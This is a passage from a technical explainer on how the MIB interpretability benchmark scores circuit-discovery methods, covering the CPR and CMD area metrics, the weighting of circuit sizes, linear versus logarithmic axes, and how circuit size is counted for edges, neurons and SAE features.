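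Overshoot can also determine which method scores better. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested their own method, JuntaLearner, against the published circuits of Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr), a 2026 method that learns its scores by training. Across 12 combinations of model and task, MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot, but JuntaLearner had a much lower (better) CMD, averaging about 0.24 against 0.92. MIB's random circuits have CMDs between 0.68 and 0.75, so by this measure MAttr's circuits were further from the full model than random ones. This comparison is approximate because the random circuits consist of edges and MAttr's of whole components. Random circuits cannot do much worse than this because they mostly stay near f = 0, at a distance of 1 from f = 1, whereas overshoot can take f any distance above 1.

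### Does a high score identify a mechanism?

Mueller and colleagues consider both aims valid. Arad and colleagues suggest using CPR to find circuits that make the model perform well, and CMD to explain the full algorithm behind a behaviour, including unwanted behaviour. This division is reasonable, but it leaves open how much we can learn from either score about the computation that the intact model performs.

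A high CPR means that a method has found a strong subnetwork. The edges the method selects carry enough information to favour the right answer while the rest of the model processes the counterfactual prompt, which is useful evidence about where the information travels. But the further CPR rises above 1, the less the circuits behave like the model they came from.

The data used for discovery can have a similar effect. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits found on one task with circuits found on an even mixture of two tasks, all at 5% of the model's size. In one case, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the single-task circuit had f = 0.80 on its task, and the mixture circuit had f = 1.25 on that same task. The mixture circuit was better by CPR, although half of its data came from the other task, but slightly worse by CMD, because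 its f was 0.25 away from the full model's value of 1, compared with 0.20 for the single-task circuit.

A low CMD comes closer to what most people mean by explaining a model, but CMD by itself does not favour circuits that contain the harmful components. In the five-edge example from the previous section, a circuit with only the +2.0 and +0.9 edges has f = 0.97, so it matches the full model almost perfectly without either of the negative edges. The three strongest edges, which include a negative one, give f = 0.77. In MIB, circuits include harmful components because of the magnitude rule.

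Errors on different prompts can also cancel, because m is usually an average over the dataset. A circuit that doubles the model's preference on half the prompts and shows no preference on the other half can have f = 1 overall, and a CMD of 0 if this happens at every circuit size.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often the worse of two equal-sized circuits scores higher on faithfulness. On three of their four tasks, they counted a circuit as better if it matched the full model's answers more often on new prompts. On the fourth, they counted valid answers instead. Their main measure of faithfulness, which fits the second aim, was how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the full model's. Among circuits found by EAP, EAP-IG and two other methods, the worse circuit scored higher on this measure in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. This also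 happened in some pairs when they measured faithfulness by logit difference.

Geng and colleagues think this happens because ablation changes the inputs of the components inside the circuit, so a circuit can score well because it happens to suit the replacement values. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases of this kind, the preference switched to the better circuit in 96. They compared individual circuits, so their results don't provide an error rate for CPR or CMD. Their standard for a better circuit also depends on running it with the rest of the model ablated, so it is a second test of behaviour and not direct evidence about mechanisms.

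Direct evidence requires a model whose circuit is already known. Following an earlier project called InterpBench, Mueller and colleagues trained such a transformer for IOI, with six layers and four heads per layer. They used AUROC, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how well each method ranks the true circuit's edges above the others. Exact patching scored 0.28, below the 0.44 from random edge scores, although it has the highest CPR of all baselines on IOI in GPT-2 small (2.30). The contrast is only suggestive, because the models are different and exact patching used fewer examples than the other methods.

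### No known best value

CMD cannot be lower than 0, but a CMD of 0 would require circuits of every size to match the full model, including one with 0.1% of the edges. The lowest CMD real circuits can reach is unknown. CMD has no known upper limit, since f can be far from 1 in either direction. CPR has no known limit at either end, since f can be negative. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, a GPT-2 circuit found on a different task had f = −0.47 on IOI.

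A best score does exist for each task, but there are far too many circuits to search for it. It also depends on the model itself, as two invented models with additive components show:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect of helpful components | +4 | +4 |
| Total effect of harmful components | −1 | −3 |
| Logit difference of the full model | 3 | 1 |
| Highest possible f | 4 / 3 = 1.33 | 4 / 1 = 4 |

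A method that finds all the helpful components and nothing else does equally well in both models, but it reaches f = 1.33 in one and f = 4 in the other. The second model's remaining components lower the right answer's score more, which makes the full-model score small and the ratio large. EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR of 3.20 on IOI in Gemma-2 and 0.99 on arithmetic in Llama-3.1, but this gap does not show that it works better on IOI in Gemma-2.

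Capping f at 1 would give CPR an upper bound, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues do this in an alternative score, but the cap removes all information about overshoot. Mueller and colleagues left their scores unbounded for this kind of reason and advise using them for relative comparisons. They also added the model with a known circuit because their scores lack clear bounds.

Two methods' scores can be compared with each other when both methods are tested with the same model, task, counterfactual prompts and selection rule. Averaging raw scores across tasks is less reliable, because the tasks with the widest range of scores dominate the average. Across the 11 combinations of model and task in MIB's main results, EAP-IG-inputs has an average CPR of 1.56 and EAP-IG-activations has 1.30. More than half of this gap comes from two combinations, IOI in Gemma-2 and IOI in Llama-3.1. The benchmark's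 leaderboard compresses each score before averaging to limit this effect.

CMD has the same problem even though its values are smaller. On this metric, EAP-IG-activations does better than EAP-IG-inputs on four of the 11 combinations, equally well on four and worse on three. But its average CMD is worse, at 0.095 against 0.068, because of two large losses on the science questions in Llama-3.1.

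## How much each circuit size counts in the area

The ten measurements in MIB's sweep do not count equally towards CPR and CMD. Each circuit's weight depends on the distance to the neighbouring sizes, and the gaps between large sizes are much wider than those between small ones. The 50% circuit alone has 40% of the weight, while the six circuits with up to 5% of the edges together have about 7%.

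### From ten measurements to one score

Mueller and colleagues estimate both areas with the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the strips underneath. Between two neighbouring sizes k₁ and k₂, the strip has the area

(k₂ − k₁) · (f(k₁) + f(k₂)) / 2

For example, if f is 0.8 at 20% of the edges and 0.9 at 50%, the strip is 0.3 wide and has an average height of 0.85, so it adds 0.255 to CPR.

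Each strip's height is the average of the measurements at its two edges. Every measurement except the first and last borders two strips, so its weight in the total is half the distance between the sizes before and after it. For the 50% circuit, this is (1 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.4. The smallest circuit and the full model each border only one strip, so each one's weight is half the width of that strip. The weights below come from applying this rule to MIB's budgets, not from the benchmark paper.

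| Budget k | Weight | Running total | Change in f that moves CPR by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 20 |
| 0.2% | 0.002 | 0.0025 | 5 |
| 0.5% | 0.004 | 0.0065 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 0.0075 | 0.014 | 1.33 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.034 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 0.04 | 0.074 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.075 | 0.149 | 0.13 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.349 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.749 | 0.025 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0.999 | f is always 1 |

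CPR is a weighted sum of the ten values of f. The weights add up to 0.999 instead of 1 because the sweep starts at 0.1% of the edges.

CMD applies the same weights to the distance between f and 1. This can slightly overstate the area when the curve crosses f = 1 between two measurements. Suppose f is 0.8 at 20% and 1.2 at 50%. The distance is 0.2 at both sizes, so the strip adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to CMD. But a straight line between the two points crosses f = 1 halfway, so the area between that line and f = 1 is only 0.03.

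The same weights apply to results outside the benchmark paper. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* uses the same ten sizes and the trapezoidal rule. Arad and colleagues also kept MIB's sizes and area scores for the shared task.

### Small circuits barely affect the score

MIB reports its scores to two decimal places. To change CPR by 0.01, the f of the 1% circuit would have to change by 1.33, which is more than the difference in f between the empty circuit and the full model. For the 50% circuit, a change of 0.025 in f is enough.

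The circuit sizes that researchers usually want to interpret therefore have almost no effect on the area. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the edges, and the two budgets in that range have a combined weight of 0.0275.

The score gives little reward for finding small circuits, as two hypothetical methods show. For each method, f is 0 below a certain circuit size and 1 from that size on. The first reaches f = 1 at 0.5% of the edges and the second at 5%, which in GPT-2 small is 162 and 1,624 edges. Their CPRs are 0.997 and 0.965, so finding a circuit ten times smaller raises CPR by about 0.03. The second method could make up the difference by raising f at the 50% budget from 1 to 1.08, but that would be overshoot in a circuit of 16,245 edges, which nobody is likely to inspect.

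This weighting fits poorly with the benchmark's aim of rewarding circuits that are both small and faithful. The area combines the two criteria, but it gives most of the credit for faithfulness in circuits that are no longer small.

High CPRs also have to come mainly from large circuits. In the CPR of 3.20 on IOI in Gemma-2, the nine circuits smaller than the full model must contribute 2.95. Even if f were 5 for all six circuits up to the 5% budget, those six would contribute only 0.37, and the circuits at 10%, 20% and 50% would still need an average f of about 3.8.

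Half of the total width lies between the last two budgets, 50% and 100%, with no measurements in between. The rule assumes that f moves in a straight line from its value at 50% to 1 at 100%. This is doubtful with signed selection, because the edges with the most negative scores enter last. Suppose f is 1.5 at 50%, stays there until 90%, and then falls in a straight line to 1 at 100%. The true area of the last strip would be 0.725, but the rule gives 0.625.

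### Evidence for a linear axis

The weights above assume that MIB measures the width of each strip in proportions of edges, rather than on a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase in size takes up the same width. The formulas in the benchmark paper integrate over k itself, so the axis is linear, and the scores of random circuits confirm this.

For this baseline, Mueller and colleagues give every edge a random score between −1 and 1, build circuits from these scores as usual, and average the results over three random seeds. Random edges rarely form a working path for the task. If f is therefore 0 up to the 50% budget, only the full model's weight counts:

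CPR = 0.25 × 1 = 0.25

CMD = 0.999 − 0.25 = 0.749

The published scores for random circuits on IOI in GPT-2 small are a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. On a logarithmic axis scaled to a total width of 1, the same curve would have a CPR of 0.05 and a CMD of 0.95. To get a CPR of 0.25 on that axis, random circuits would have to recover much of the behaviour well before they contain all the edges. For instance, f could be about 0.85 at both 20% and 50% of the edges.

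The rest of the CPR results support the same conclusion. Of the 97 values in the main table of baselines, 16 are between 0.25 and 0.27, and only three are lower. Scores cluster at 0.25 because a method gets that score when its circuits recover nothing. On a logarithmic axis, they would cluster near 0.05.

Random circuits do slightly better in some models. In Gemma-2, their CPR is 0.32 on both the synthetic multiple-choice task and the easier set of science questions. If circuits up to 20% still have f = 0, the extra 0.07 above 0.25 corresponds to f ≈ 0.18 at the 50% budget (0.07 / 0.4).

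The baseline's 0.25 also depends on the lack of measurements above 50%. If f stayed at 0 until a circuit contained 90% of the edges, the true area would be 0.05. A useless ranking therefore gets a CPR of 0.25 under MIB's procedure, but that score would change if the benchmark added a budget of 75%.

The benchmark paper's figure illustrating CPR and CMD shows what the two areas are, but readers cannot judge from its shading how much each part of the curve contributes. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, with evenly spaced marks at 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Circuits with up to 10% of the edges therefore take up two thirds of the axis but only a tenth of the range that the score covers, while those with 50% to 100% take up a tenth of the axis but half of the range.

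### The budget or the actual size

If a circuit is smaller than its budget allows, it could be placed on the size axis at either its budget or its actual size. Mueller and colleagues' description is compatible with both. In their integrals, k is the proportion of edges in the circuit, but in their procedure it is an upper limit on that proportion.

This makes little difference for most of the baselines. Top-n selection keeps adding edges until the budget is full, so the two values are nearly equal. For the same reason, we cannot tell from the random baseline which value MIB uses.

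The choice matters more for methods that remove disconnected edges after selection, and for entrants in the shared task who upload a separate circuit for each budget. Since the budgets are upper limits, an entrant could reuse a small circuit at larger budgets. Suppose a method has f = 2 at 10%, 1.5 at 20% and 1.2 at 50% (invented figures). The part of the curve above 10% then has an area of 1.13. Submitting the 10% circuit again for the 20% and 50% budgets changes this as follows:

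| | Area above 10% |
|---|---|
| Three different circuits | 1.13 |
| 10% circuit reused, placed at each budget | 1.55 |
| 10% circuit reused, placed at its actual size | 1.35 |

Placing circuits at their actual size reduces the gain but does not remove it, because the trapezoidal rule then connects f = 2 at 10% to f = 1 at 100% with a single straight line. In both cases, CPR rises even though the method has found nothing new.

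Reusing a circuit at larger sizes can also be legitimate. If a method finds a circuit with 2% of the edges and f = 1, there is no reason to make it less faithful by adding edges until it reaches 50%. A method that produces one ranking for all sizes cannot reuse a circuit this way, which may explain part of the difference between its score and that of a method with separate circuits.

### A ranking that depends on the axis

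The choice between a linear and a logarithmic axis can decide which of two methods wins. Consider two invented methods:

| Budget | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f, method A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| f, method B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Method A recovers 85% of the behaviour with 1% of the edges but never quite reaches full faithfulness. Method B recovers none of the behaviour until it has 10% of the edges, and all of it from then on. Most people looking for a circuit to study would choose A, because in GPT-2 small A's 1% circuit has 324 edges, while B needs 3,249 to recover any of the behaviour.

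On MIB's linear axis, B has the higher CPR, at 0.925 to A's 0.921. A's lead at the five budgets from 0.2% to 5% adds 0.063 to its area relative to B's, but its shortfall of 0.1 at 10%, 20% and 50% subtracts 0.0675. Neither curve exceeds 1, so CMD gives the same ranking, with 0.074 for B and 0.078 for A.

A CMD of 0.074 would be respectable in the benchmark. EAP-IG-inputs, one of the strongest baselines, has a higher (worse) CMD in four of the 11 combinations of model and task. A method can therefore have a low CMD even if it fails completely at every circuit size up to 5%.

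On a logarithmic axis, A clearly wins, with 0.74 against 0.38. Every budget has a weight between 0.10 and 0.12, except the first and last, at 0.05 each. Circuits with up to 5% of the edges make up about 62% of the score instead of 7%.

### Linear, logarithmic or something else

Other ways to average the same measurements also favour A, although by very different margins. In this table, the last column gives the score of a method with f = 0 at every size below the full model:

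| Average | Weight of circuits up to 5% | A | B | f = 0 below 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 0.1–100% (MIB) | 7% | 0.921 | 0.925 | 0.25 |
| Linear, 0.1–50% | 15% | 0.893 | 0.852 | 0 |
| Linear, 0.1–5% | 100% | 0.830 | 0 | 0 |
| Logarithmic, 0.1–100% | 62% | 0.738 | 0.384 | 0.05 |
| Plain mean of the ten values | 60% | 0.715 | 0.400 | 0.10 |

A **linear axis** shows how faithful a method's circuits are on average if every proportion of edges is equally likely. It gives each additional edge the same weight, and the lower limit of the range hardly affects the score. Starting at 0.01% instead of 0.1% would change the score of A or B by less than 0.001. A linear axis suits someone who wants to know whether a ranking holds across the whole model, for example to decide how much of the model can be removed before a behaviour suffers.

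A **logarithmic axis** instead gives every tenfold range of circuit sizes equal weight. The two methods that succeed from 0.5% and from 5% would then differ by a third of the total score, instead of 0.03. This better fits the aim of finding small circuits, but the axis cannot start at 0, because the logarithm of 0 is undefined, and the choice of starting point affects the score. If the sweep began at 0.01% (three edges in GPT-2 small) and f were 0 there, A would fall from 0.74 to 0.55 and B from 0.38 to 0.29. The logarithmic score is also probably noisier, because it gives more weight to very small circuits, where adding or removing a single edge can change f a great deal.

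The function described in *Area under curve*, from the circuit-discovery library auto_circuit, applies the trapezoidal rule on either a linear or a logarithmic size axis. It first subtracts the score at size 0 from every measurement, and on the logarithmic axis it skips the strip that starts at size 0. It does not divide by the width of the range, so the areas on the two axes are in different units.

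To average over tasks, auto_circuit divides each method's area by that of random circuits on the same task. With the idealized random curve from the last column of the table, A scores 3.68 on a linear axis and 14.7 on a logarithmic one, while B scores 3.70 and 7.6. The ratio makes tasks easier to compare, but it is sensitive to small changes in the random area when that area is small. If random circuits had f = 0.1 at the 50% budget instead of 0, A's logarithmic score would drop from 14.7 to 11.9 with no change in A itself.

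**Capping the range** limits the comparison to circuits below a certain size, such as those small enough to inspect. Even a cap at 50%, the largest size that MIB measures, puts A ahead of B. The cap removes the last strip of the area, which gave B an advantage of 0.025 without any new measurement because it only connects the 50% circuit to the full model. It also lowers the score of a useless ranking from 0.25 to 0, which is easier to read.

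The cap is difficult to choose. Mueller and colleagues integrate over sizes so that no threshold affects the comparison, and a 5% cap would reintroduce one. Someone who expected to need 10% of the edges would object that this cap gives B a score of 0. Using the full range only appears to avoid the choice, because its weights already favour sizes from 20% upwards.

A **plain mean** describes performance only at the ten chosen sizes. It is close to the logarithmic average because each budget is 2 or 2.5 times the one before. It is the easiest score to compute and explain, but it depends on how many budgets the researcher places in each part of the range. Adding measurements at 30% and 40%, where A would presumably stay at 0.9 and B at 1, would raise B's mean from 0.40 to 0.50 and A's from 0.715 to 0.746. The trapezoidal scores would not change on either axis, because the new points lie on the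 straight lines between existing points.

A logarithmic axis or a low cap on circuit size is better than MIB's linear axis for finding circuits that people can study. The linear score is still usable if readers treat it as a measure of large circuits and look at the curve itself for small ones. All of these averages come from the same ten values of f, so publishing those values would let anyone recompute a ranking with a different axis or cap without rerunning the models.

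## Counting size when circuits are made of different parts

Plotting faithfulness against circuit size requires one measure of size, but circuits made of edges, nodes and neurons don't share one. For example, a circuit consisting of a single attention head in GPT-2 small contains one of the model's 156 nodes, or 0.64%. If we count the head's outgoing edges instead, the circuit contains 1.26% of the model's edges when the head is in the first layer and less than 0.01% when it is in the last.

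Letting each method use its own unit would not solve the problem. A 1% budget would allow one node, 324 edges or about 1,200 neurons, which may not be equally large parts of the model. Even the number of nodes depends on how a node is defined. *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) splits every attention head into a query, a key, a value and an output node, which would give GPT-2 small 588 nodes instead of 156.

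### The weighted edge count

Mueller and colleagues measure every circuit's size in edges, using two assumptions. A node counts as all of its outgoing edges. If a circuit includes only n of a node's d neurons, each of those edges counts as n/d of an edge. Neurons here are the dimensions of the node's output, so d is usually the width of the residual stream, which is 768 in GPT-2 small.

The result is the weighted edge count:

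size(C) = sum over edges u → v in the circuit of: (neurons of u in the circuit) / (all neurons of u)

MIB divides a circuit's weighted edge count by the number of edges in the model and compares the resulting proportion with the budget k. In a circuit made of edges, every source node keeps all its neurons, so each edge counts as 1 and the weighted count equals the ordinary edge count. If a circuit contains 192 of the 768 neurons of a node with 100 outgoing edges, those neurons count as 100 × 192/768 = 25 edges.

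### Costs in GPT-2 small

A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges: 396 to the query, key and value inputs of the 132 heads in later layers, 12 to the MLP blocks and 1 to the final output. This number falls by 37 with each layer, because the head's output can reach 12 fewer heads, with three inputs each, and one fewer MLP block.

| Node | Outgoing edges | Share of the model | Smallest budget it fits | Cost of one neuron, in edges |
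|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded text | 445 | 1.37% | 2% | 0.58 |
| Head in layer 1 | 409 | 1.26% | 2% | 0.53 |
| Head in layer 6 | 224 | 0.69% | 1% | 0.29 |
| Head in layer 11 | 39 | 0.12% | 0.2% | 0.05 |
| Head in layer 12 | 2 | 0.006% | 0.1% | 0.003 |

These figures use Hanna and colleagues' total of 32,491 edges, which counts a head's three inputs separately. If the three inputs counted as one, the model would have 11,611 edges, and a first-layer head would have 145 of them, or 1.25%. How the inputs are counted therefore hardly affects proportions.

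How edges are counted does affect absolute numbers. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu et al., 2026) gives 11,467 edges for Pythia-160m, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, like GPT-2 small. That total fits a graph with one edge into each head from each earlier component. It is 144 lower than the same count for GPT-2 small because Pythia runs the heads and the MLP block of a layer in parallel, so no edge connects them. A circuit of 500 edges is 1.5% of GPT-2 small when edges into a head's query, key and value inputs are counted separately, and 4.4% of Pythia-160m when they are counted as one.

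When circuits are built from whole nodes, a method that ranks a first-layer head highest cannot include it until the budget reaches 2%. At small sizes, a single submodule exceeded the budget, which left the circuit empty at several points on the curve. Mueller and colleagues therefore always run NAP and NAP-IG on neurons. Even the smallest budget, 32 edges, has room for 60 neurons from a first-layer head. It could instead hold all 12 heads of the last layer, which together count as only 24 edges.

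The empty circuits would have made little difference to the area. The four budgets up to 1% have a combined weight of 0.014, so a method that would otherwise have f = 1 at all four would lose 0.014 in CPR. The problem is also smaller in larger models. By the same count, a first-layer head makes up about 0.19% of Llama-3.1 8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it fits the 0.2% budget.

### Edges that lead out of the circuit

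The convention counts many edges that cannot affect the result. The IOI circuit includes four heads that lower the probability of the repeated name, two in the eighth layer and two in the ninth. Counted as whole nodes, they have 2 × 150 + 2 × 113 = 526 outgoing edges, or 1.6% of the model's edges.

In a circuit of these four heads, only 16 of the 526 edges end inside the circuit or at the output. Twelve connect the earlier pair to the inputs of the later pair, and four lead to the output. The other 510 lead to nodes outside the circuit. The test overwrites the outputs of those nodes, so these edges can't affect the answer.

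How much a node adds to circuit size also depends on its depth. A first-layer head counts about 200 times as much as a last-layer head, regardless of what either does for the task. This helps methods that find late components. NAP ranks neurons by estimated effect and ignores how much they add to circuit size, so a selection rule that weighed effect against size might produce better curves from the same scores.

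Edge methods have a further advantage over methods that select whole nodes. Any circuit of whole nodes is also an edge circuit with the same size and f, but most edge circuits don't correspond to any set of whole nodes. At a given budget, the best edge circuit is therefore at least as good as the best circuit of whole nodes. It isn't necessarily as good as the best neuron circuit, because an edge circuit has to take all 768 dimensions of an edge or none, while a neuron circuit can take just the useful ones.

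In defence of the convention, a person who proposes a node circuit does claim all those edges, since they don't specify which connections matter and the test keeps them all. If size is supposed to measure how much of the model the test keeps, omitting the extra edges from the count would understate the size of node circuits.

Experiments by Makou and colleagues show how much extra edges can affect the results. They used ACDC, which removes edges one at a time as long as the output barely changes, to find circuits in five Pythia models on a copying task. In this task, the input contains a random sequence such as A B C D, followed later by A B C, and the model must continue with D. They tested the resulting 75 circuits with both edge-level and source-level evaluation. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edges, while source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any node that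 has at least one selected outgoing edge.

Source-level evaluation amounts to testing a node circuit while reporting the size of an edge circuit, and it raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. In GPT-2 small, for example, a circuit with one edge from each of the 12 first-layer heads has 12 edges, but source-level evaluation would keep 12 × 409 = 4,908 edges, or 15% of the model's edges.

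This is good evidence for counting the edges between nodes in the circuit, because they can carry information that the selected edges do not, but it does not justify counting edges that lead out of the circuit. A better rule for whole nodes would count only the edges between nodes in the circuit and the edges from those nodes to the output. The four heads would then count as 16 edges instead of 526. However, the number of edges a node adds would depend on which other nodes are already in the circuit, so it would be harder to match a target size exactly.

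For the neuron circuits in MIB, the difference between the two rules is probably smaller. A large neuron circuit can include a few dimensions of nearly every node, in which case few edges lead to a node entirely outside the circuit.

### Results for NAP and NAP-IG

The benchmark's final results show a large gap between neuron and edge circuits, though not always in the same direction.

| | IOI, GPT-2 small: CPR | CMD | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B: CPR | CMD |
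|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | 0.28 | 0.38 | 1.69 | 0.32 |
| NAP-IG | 0.76 | 0.27 | 1.87 | 0.33 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.05 | 0.14 |
| Random edges | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

On IOI in GPT-2 small, both neuron methods are clearly worse than both edge methods, and NAP's CPR is barely above that of random edges. Mueller and colleagues suggest that node-level circuits do poorly because each node adds many edges to the circuit.

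That explanation is probably incomplete. The seven budgets up to 10% have a combined weight of 0.149, so even if NAP's circuits had f = 0 at all of them, they would add only 0.149 to its CMD of 0.38. The remaining 0.23 would have to come from the circuits at 20% and 50%, where f would be nearly 0.4 away from 1 on average. (It could be closer only if some small circuits were further from the full model than the empty circuit is.) NAP therefore seems to select poorly even when it can keep a large part of the model. Selecting whole neurons may contribute to this, because a neuron can help the task through one connection and harm it through another, and the method cannot keep one connection without the other.

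Multiple-choice questions give the opposite result on CPR. In Llama-3.1, NAP-IG has the highest CPR of the baselines, followed by NAP. NAP-IG also leads on the hidden test prompts, with 1.84. However, its CMD is more than twice that of EAP-IG-inputs. The neurons it ranks highest push towards the right answer more strongly than the full model does, but the circuits it builds by magnitude match the model less closely. Each of the two test sets for this task has only 50 questions, so small differences between methods mean little, but this difference is large.

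The same pattern appears in Gemma-2 on multiple-choice questions, where NAP-IG has a CPR of 1.71 and a CMD of 0.29, compared with 1.64 and 0.06 for EAP-IG-inputs. Across all 11 combinations of model and task, NAP-IG never has a better CMD than EAP or EAP-IG-inputs. On both sets of science questions in Llama-3.1, NAP and NAP-IG have a CPR of 0.26, about the same as random edges. The weighted edge count therefore doesn't prevent neuron circuits from getting the best CPR, although it may make this less common.

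Results from the model with a known circuit do not depend on how size is counted, because AUROC uses only the ranking of the edges. On this model, NAP scores 0.30 and NAP-IG 0.62, compared with 0.73 for EAP and 0.44 for random scores. But this comparison also favors edge methods, because the known circuit is a list of edges and a node's score does not distinguish which of its outgoing edges are in the circuit.

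### Edges at separate token positions

In all the circuits discussed so far, an edge is present at every token position or at none. In IOI, a head may matter only at the second "John", but the circuit also keeps it at "store". *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay et al.) treats each position's copy of an edge as a separate edge. It also adds edges between positions, along which an attention head reads queries, keys and values.

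Splitting edges in this way gives the graph for GPT-2 small about 593,000 edges on average on one version of the IOI prompts, roughly 18 times the usual number. The total depends on prompt length, so the same model has a different number of edges for each task.

Position-specific scores also change which edges look important. When a method adds up an edge's scores over positions, positive and negative effects can cancel. On IOI in GPT-2 small, a ranking that prevents this cancellation differs from the usual one in 17.1% of its top 1% of edges, compared with 3.9% for rankings made by the same method from different samples of the data. Adding up scores can also rank an edge with small effects at many positions above an edge with a large effect at one.

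Haklay and colleagues plotted curves for the greater-than task, using 500 prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" to find circuits and another 500 to test them. Position-aware circuits reached similar faithfulness to ordinary ones with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Some of this reduction may come from how edges are counted. The prompt has 12 tokens, so an ordinary edge counts as 12 edges in the larger graph, while a position-aware circuit that uses it at one position includes only one. But this accounts for a factor of 12 at most, so a reduction of several orders of magnitude must also reflect a better choice of edges.

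MIB has no rule for such circuits, but its treatment of neurons suggests one. An edge kept at one of T positions could count as 1/T of an edge, just as one of d neurons counts as 1/d of a node's edges. An ordinary circuit would then have the same size in both graphs. Edges between positions would still need their own rule, because they have no equivalent in the ordinary graph.

Prompts of different lengths are also hard to compare. Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into spans by role, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. An edge between two spans stands for all the edges between their tokens, so the same circuit has more edges on some prompts than on others. The curves show its average size.

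### Neurons and learned features

Neurons and attention heads often take part in several unrelated computations, so many researchers build circuits from learned features instead, most often those of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite a hidden vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People can often interpret these features, so a circuit made of them may be easier to understand, but its size is hard to compare with that of other circuits.

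The possible units in a single model differ widely in number. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives three totals for Gemma-2 2B:

| Unit | Number in Gemma-2 2B | 1% of them |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 234 | 2 |
| MLP neurons | 239,616 | 2,396 |
| SAE features | 425,984 | 4,260 |

Most features are irrelevant to any given prompt. Only features whose activation differs between the original prompt and its counterfactual get a nonzero score, and each example has about 10,700 to 31,100 of them. A circuit with 1% of all features could therefore contain 14% to 40% of those that could matter for one example.

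The word "neuron" also has two meanings in this literature. The 239,616 neurons in the table are the activations inside the MLP blocks, just after the nonlinear step. MIB instead counts the dimensions of each node's output, which gives 539,136 neurons for the 234 nodes of Gemma-2 2B.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, averaged over four tasks. Using activations instead of outputs also closed much of the gap with SAE features. The number of available units cannot explain this, because an MLP block usually has about four times as many activations as outputs. The paper's hypothesis is that the nonlinear step acts on each activation separately, which makes individual activations meaningful in a way that single output dimensions are not. If so, NAP and NAP-IG may do badly in MIB partly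 because they select output dimensions, and their results should not count against neuron circuits in general.

The weighted edge count does not extend easily to SAE features. The dictionaries used for Gemma-2 have 16,384 features for each layer, of which about 100 are active at a time. One feature could count as 1/16,384 of the layer's edges or as 1/100, which is about 164 times as much. Under the first count, training a dictionary twice as large would halve the weight of every feature. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the features also describe the residual stream after a layer, which combines the outputs of all earlier nodes, so a feature has no single source node whose outgoing edges one could count.

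SAEs introduce an error term as well. The features never reproduce the original vector exactly, and the part they miss can contain information that the model uses. A researcher who tests a feature circuit has to do something with this remainder:

- Leaving it at its original value gives the circuit information that its size doesn't include.
- Ablating it lowers f because of flaws in the SAE, even if the circuit contains all the right features.
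- Treating it as an additional component makes the information visible in the circuit, but that component is a full-width vector that nobody can interpret, and it is unclear how much it should count.

Mueller and colleagues keep the original error in the part of MIB that tests SAE features, which is separate from the circuit track. No choice is clearly right, but two feature circuits of equal size are comparable only if their tests treat the error the same way.

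Recent papers on neurons and features avoid conversion by reporting circuit sizes in those units. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) counts neurons and finds a separate circuit for each of 16 prompts, such as "The cat saw a mouse and started to". For each prompt, it reports the faithfulness at exactly 20 neurons and the size of the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.95. Such a circuit exists within the limit of 50 neurons for 15 of the prompts. These numbers are easy to understand, but a circuit for one prompt can leave out neurons used only for other prompts, so it should be smaller than a circuit for a whole task.

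*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tests circuits made of SAE features on the task of judging whether sentences are grammatical. It tests features by ablating them in the language model itself, but it tests edges by setting coefficients to zero in a linear approximation of the model. Faithfulness as a function of the number of edges therefore describes the approximation, and a small set of edges that is faithful there may not be faithful in the model.

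### Weights and whole paths

Some methods prune the model's individual weights, so their circuits have a size in weights that is independent of their size in edges. Yu and colleagues point out that a component stays connected to all its neighbours unless all its weights are removed. A circuit could have 2% of the model's weights and still contain all its edges. Their own method, DiscoGP, learns which weights and which edges to keep, so its circuits have both a proportion of weights and a proportion of edges. The neuron rule would not work well for converting weights to edges, because it relies on a component sending out less when part of it is missing, and a component with few weights left can still produce a full-width output.

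Other methods select whole paths from the input to the output. GPT-2 small has about 2.7 × 10²² such paths if a head's query, key and value inputs count separately, so the proportion of paths selected would be a useless measure of size. The practical alternative is to count the distinct edges in the selected paths.

But a set of edges can contain more paths than the method selected. Suppose a method selects the paths A → C → D and B → C → E. Their four edges also form the paths A → C → E and B → C → D. MIB defines entries by nodes and edges, so it would test all four paths. A path method's MIB score therefore measures the edges its paths use, even if the method deliberately left out some combinations of those edges.

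## How methods rank on the benchmark

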